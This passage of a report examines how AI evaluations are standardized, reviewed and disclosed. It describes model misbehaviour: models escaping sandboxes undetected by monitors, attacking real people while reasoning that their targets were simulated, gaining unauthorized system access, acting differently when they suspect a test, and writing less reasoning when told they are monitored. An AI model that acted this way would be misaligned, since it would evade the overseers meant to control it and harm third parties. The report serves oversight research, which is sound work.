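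This gives the United States considerable influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the earlier consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, and that the United States takes part in the Network partly to promote practices that "reflect American values." Krasner's argument that powerful states choose among workable standards seems relevant. But the guidance also draws on British methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and recommends British and Singaporean testing software. Most of its advice concerns matters such as record-keeping, where no country has much to lose by adopting another's draft.

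Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that the American draft should go further and have evaluators treat reliability, as well as accuracy, as an objective. Suppose one model always solves the same half of a set of tasks, while another solves every task half the time. Both average 50%, but a business could plan around the first far more easily. In the third exercise, Model F had mixed results on 57% of the InterCode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others.

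### The same grading but different prompts

The guidance always requires comparable scoring, but it lets evaluators adapt their prompts to each model when they want to measure ability. Suppose an evaluator gives two models a chemistry test and tells both to answer in one line. Model X does well, but Model Y makes mistakes because it needs more space to work through the problem. The test fairly compares how the models respond to that instruction, but it underestimates how much chemistry Model Y can do. An evaluator worried about dangerous knowledge would want to let Model Y reason at length.

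Elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's abilities, can easily inflate scores. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on 200 questions, and the model's true success rate is 80%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would on average be about 4 points too high. The inflation would be smaller if the prompts tended to fail on the same questions.

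To avoid this, the Network advises evaluators to use two to five questions for initial exploration, 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompt, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With 200 questions, that might leave 50 for the final test. The standard error would then be 5.7 points, twice as large as with all 200, so the split removes the bias but makes the score less precise. A large benchmark makes the split easier, because evaluators can tune the prompt on a smaller share of the questions.

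Two institutes could follow this advice and still get different scores. The guidance is to record every prompt they try and why they changed it, but it doesn't specify how long to keep looking for a better one. If the British and American institutes repeated their SQuAD2.0 test under the guidance, they could probably use their records to explain a nine-point gap sooner, but one institute might still have worked harder on its prompt than the other.

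Using the same grader does not guarantee comparable scores either. In the second exercise, one grader scored all ten languages but was much less reliable in Japanese than in some others. The Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. That sample may need to be large. If only 7.5% of responses are unacceptable, as with Model 2 in Japanese, 100 responses would contain about seven or eight unacceptable ones, too few to estimate how often the grader misses them.

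### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance mainly covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, which try to make a model misbehave, and tests of propensities, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes studies of how much AI helps people perform a task. Agents raise extra problems, so the guidance leaves them mostly to other documents, although the Network thinks many of the same practices apply to them.

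Much of what the members have tested together therefore falls outside their written agreement. The second exercise tested safeguards and the third tested agents, so only the first, which used math and reading questions, clearly falls within the guidance. According to UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. It can help an evaluator measure how many hacking tasks a model completes, but not decide whether a model that completes 60% of them is too dangerous to release. ICH made a similar choice when it fixed the length of animal studies and left each regulator to judge the findings. But drug regulators already had the legal power to refuse a medicine and long experience of interpreting such studies, while most governments are still working out how they should respond to AI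 test results.

Secrecy limits the agreement further. In an essay that UK AISI summarizes, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. That is sensible, but institutes cannot repeat each other's tests without seeing the questions.

### Problems that a kilogram does not pose

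AI tests have no common unit. Two one-kilogram weights are together as heavy as one two-kilogram weight, but a score of 80 does not represent twice the ability of a score of 40. Even on a single test, equal gains can mean different things. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 55% has cut them by a tenth. In the hacking strand, the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any other factor the institutes examined, so neither benchmark's score could serve as a general measure of hacking ability.

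Evaluators also disagree about whether tests measure the right thing. A balance clearly measures mass, but a benchmark for deception might only measure how well a model recognizes a trick question. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI benchmarks and audits often have this weakness and also generalize poorly to real use. The paper came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from China. Models that notice they are being tested add to the problem, and in the third exercise some agents remarked that their surroundings were simulated.

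A test can also become too easy. The Network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated even in 2024: the best models scored so high that evaluators could barely distinguish them. Once a model scores 96.4%, later models can improve on it by at most 3.6 points. Evaluators then need a harder test, but they cannot compare the new results with earlier ones unless they run some models on both tests.

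Publishing the questions creates another difficulty, because a developer may then train its next model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model can score well from memory. Weighing an object, by contrast, does not change what it weighs the next time. Keeping the questions secret prevents such training but means that fewer people can check the test.

*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST launched a voluntary program that runs models on hidden test data, beginning with image analysis in fields such as quantum science. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version contains few datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the test data hidden should reduce leaks, but developers and other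 governments have to trust NIST's questions and grading.

Finally, AI test results go out of date quickly. Countries still use 2006 emission factors for coal because coal burns much as it did then, but developers have already replaced Llama-3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with newer models. Conclusions about test methods can also go out of date. The third exercise found almost no benefit from allowing more than 2.5 million tokens, but UK AISI warned that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens. The Network's guidance also cites British research in which higher token limits led to more successes on hacking tasks. An evaluator who adopted the 2025 limit as a permanent standard could underestimate later models.

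A key comparison that takes five years can still be useful, because the institutes will still be measuring the same quantities when it ends. A comparison of AI tests has to finish in months for its results to cover models that people still use.

### Proposals for a science of AI measurement

Some researchers want to build a theory of AI measurement before, or alongside, common tests. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, says that evaluators use methods whose results mostly can't be compared. He proposes combining metrology with psychometrics, which measures traits that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. He would use metrology for physical properties of AI hardware and psychometrics for behavior such as scheming.

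Perrier also draws on the representational theory of measurement, which specifies when numbers can stand for relationships between things. To put models on a single scale of capability, for instance, evaluators need a consistent ordering: if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. That can fail. Suppose three tests rank three models like this:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
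|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | A | B | C |
| **Middle** | B | C | A |
| **Worst** | C | A | B |

Suppose three AI systems take three tests, and A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If "more capable" means winning on most tests, no set of numbers can represent the ranking. An evaluator could average the scores instead, but the winner would then depend on how much weight each test received. The theory does not determine the weights, though it can show when a single capability score conceals a choice of weights. Perrier outlines a research program but does not provide a scale that institutes could start using.

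Statistical proposals are closer to practical use. In February 2026, NIST demonstrated one approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It uses a family of statistical models that can treat each answer as depending on both the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. In many cases, this estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The British institute used a related method in the third exercise. Evaluators can use such methods to tell whether a two-point lead is probably due to chance, but not whether a benchmark measures the right ability.

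Song and colleagues argue that better measurement would allow smaller safety margins. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it scores above 50 on a test. If the score could be off by 20 points, a cautious regulator would have to act at 30. If it could be off by only 5, the regulator could wait until 45. Developers would therefore also benefit from more precise tests.

### Should governments wait before fixing methods?

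The case for waiting is that today's methods may be poor. During the third exercise, the institutes had to rewrite the judge's instructions because the first version described only ways to fail. They also found that they had not agreed in advance on which tasks were harmful. If they had made their original procedure an international standard, they might have spent years trying to change it. The mandatory guidelines for emissions reporting, for example, are 20 years old.

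A single test may also suit some users badly, because a hospital and a bank need to know different things about a chatbot. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft US framework that would help organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This is an argument for flexibility more than for delay, but widespread use of custom tests would make results harder to compare.

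Waiting to standardize tests also has drawbacks. Institutes that develop their own methods train staff and write software around them, which makes switching later more expensive. Drug companies ran duplicate studies for years before ICH began to reconcile regulators' requirements. Governments that need to decide about a model now will use whatever tests they have, standardized or not.

Governments need not settle which test is best before agreeing on how to record tests. Whichever benchmark it uses, an institute can save its prompts, settings and raw outputs, keep tuning questions separate from final ones, and check its graders against people. These practices should remain useful when models change, and they would have saved the institutes time in 2024. The Network's guidance takes roughly this approach, prescribing procedures but leaving the choice of benchmark open. A standard report template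 would make the records easier to compare, but this was among the points the members had still not settled in February 2026.

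## Who checks AI evaluation reports, and what can they see?

AI companies usually write the reports on how dangerous their own models are. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released a 186-page *Risk Report* covering February to July. One part deals with the risks of automating AI research.

Anthropic rated these risks as low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of its production code and AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure of its rating than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests of research tasks.

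In November METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative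 than "less than two".

This was a disagreement about how to describe an uncertain number. Anthropic said its best estimate was below two. If that estimate were, for example, 1.97 with a standard uncertainty of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure exceeded two, and a reader of the public version could not have guessed that it was so close. A margin of error, like the one on a calibration certificate, would have helped.

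"Twice as fast" can also refer to different baselines. Anthropic compared its research speed with what it could do without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast the company's models were improving with their rate of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of METR's team estimated that the rate had roughly doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, and they guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If so, the rate without the extra help from AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and the extra help sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

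Anthropic did not contest METR's main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own. On November 10 the company said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

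### What METR saw and what readers saw

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

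Anthropic could also redact any nonpublic information from what METR published. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

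Such notices matter because true facts can mislead if someone chooses which ones to release. Suppose evaluators find four indicators of how much research has sped up: 1.4, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.6, which average 2. If the company redacts the two highest because they reveal how it trains its newest models, readers see an average of 1.5. With a notice, readers know not to rely on that average, though they do not know whether the missing figures were higher or lower.

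In METR's published analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. The redacted evidence may be stronger, but outsiders cannot see it to check.

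A review may have no redactions because its reviewers saw less confidential information, not because the company is more open. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they had less confidential information to reveal than the team that spent 11 weeks at the company.

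### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would instead see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

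One of the others is Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

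Drug inspectors and emissions reviewers work under quite different terms:

| | Evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI | EU drug-trial inspector | Paris Agreement emissions reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the reviewer?** | The company | Regulators | The UN climate secretariat |
| **Who pays?** | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR | The drug company, through fees to the regulator | Mostly the reviewer's own employer or government |
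| **What can the reviewer see?** | What the company agrees to show | Original patient records, contracts and computer systems | Calculation files and the government's answers |
| **Who can delay or redact?** | The company can redact; OpenAI can also ask for a delay | The company can respond but not block the findings | The government can comment before publication |
| **What can follow from a bad finding?** | Publicity and voluntary changes | Refusal or suspension of the medicine | A published recommendation |

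A drug company pays for its inspection but cannot pick the inspector, so an inspector who finds serious problems does not risk losing the next job. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission for further access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Evaluators have found mistakes even without legal powers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, it agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

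Preparing records for a reviewer can also expose a company's mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a batch the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

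METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A drug inspector could ask for proof that a problem had been fixed before the regulator approved the medicine.

### How much of a test should evaluators publish?

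Evaluators also keep some test material secret. A set of questions about making nerve agents could help someone make them, so Canada's institute would withhold such material even though it favors transparency. Evaluators may also keep harmless questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

Much of the information a second evaluator needs is not sensitive. An institute can publish the model version, the tools it allowed, the number of attempts, the grading rules and the uncertainty in the results without revealing any test questions. Readers would still not know whether the questions were good or whether the grader had marked the answers correctly.

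Publishing a random sample would help with that if the questions are not dangerous. Suppose an institute has 1,000 questions and releases 100 of them with the model's answers and grades. If outsiders find five grading errors, they can estimate the grader's error rate at about 2% to 11%, and the institute still has 900 unpublished questions. Someone else should draw the sample, since the institute might be tempted to choose questions its grader handled well.

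For dangerous questions, an institute could let a trusted institute in another country see the whole set. Before the test, the first institute could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the questions that can't be used to recover them. The second institute could then recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed or dropped a question after seeing the results.

These methods work less well for a company's commercial secrets, because the company may not want any outsider to have them. In a statement that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, the public also has some interest in keeping those details secret. That is a reason not to publish them, but a much weaker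 reason to keep them from a government reviewer bound by confidentiality, as drug regulators are when they examine a company's unpublished data. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

### When an honest report misleads

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has learned from testing models before their release. In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. A monitoring program checked their actions but could not read their written reasoning.

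凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in the weakest sandbox Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The calculation excludes episodes in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes (36% × 45%).

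Both percentages are correct. The 45% measures how good the model is at escaping when it tries, while the 16% measures how often it escaped in this test. A summary that gave only one of them could alarm or reassure readers too much, even though the institute ran the test properly and nobody misreported it. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so neither number applies directly to the product that customers use.

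It is harder to correct for what a model believes about the test. In 96% of episodes in another pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, so evaluators cannot assume that it took the situation for real. The figure does not establish that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. Even a model that was certain it was in a test could act as it would anywhere else.

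In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had run the agreed test correctly and reported the readings accurately. An AI system could also behave differently in testing than in use, even if no one at the company intended it.

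Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes. The model considers whether it is in a test in 960 of them and misbehaves in two of those. It misbehaves in four of the other 40. The overall rate is 0.6%, but the rate among the 40 is 10%, which may be a better guide to ordinary use. That 10% is uncertain because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%. The 40 episodes may also have involved different tasks, so the evaluator cannot be sure that the difference in rates comes from whether the model considered it was in a test. Evaluators could check this by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

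Anthropic measures something closer to an effect on behavior. For each transcript in its automated audits, an investigator looks inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even whether it became better or worse. The 43% cannot be compared with the 96% because they come from different tests and measure different things.

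Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. During a hacking test that the British institute ran in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

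Evaluators also have less written reasoning to examine than they once did, so even full access to a company's records may show them less. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous limit was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

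Mistakes in the setup can mislead readers too, unless the tester discloses them. On December 1, 2026, the British institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In the same report, it disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, that nobody was defending the network and that the models' safeguards were off. Readers can therefore see that the success rate may be too high, and another institute can repeat the test without the error.

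The institute had been similarly open about the July attack, which it reported in August. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work, including real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to legally requiring outside review. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for serious risks. They can skip this if a model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if they look for evaluators early enough and cannot find any. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the chapter.

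A company that does not sign can show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them but does not require an outside evaluator. But it gives the European Commission a power closer to a drug inspector's. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a company that refuses. The Act allows fines on these developers from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

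California's SB 53 (2025) requires less. Large developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but they do not have to use them. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute to standards and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

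### Cost and independence

Outside review takes scarce expertise. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If five companies each published two risk reports a year covering four types of risk, and each type needed a review of that size, the 40 reviews would occupy 20 to 25 full-time people. Large AI companies could easily afford that, but the reviewers would need to understand how developers train advanced models, and the companies are competing to hire the same people. A small developer could find even one such review expensive, which is a reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models, as the EU's Code does.

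*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Anthropic shares some of the concern about money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company agreed to pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture as a whole does not depend on the contract. Even the full $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. But Faculty, the specialist Accenture business leading the work, could depend on it much more.

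Personal ties raise the same concern. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. Disclosure helps readers judge a single report, but it does less to address the wider problem that evaluators and companies recruit from the same small group.

Using one evaluator for several companies would at least make the reports easier to compare. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot review of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A company that withheld much more than the others would have stood out. But all four had volunteered, and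 METR could not have reviewed a company that refused.
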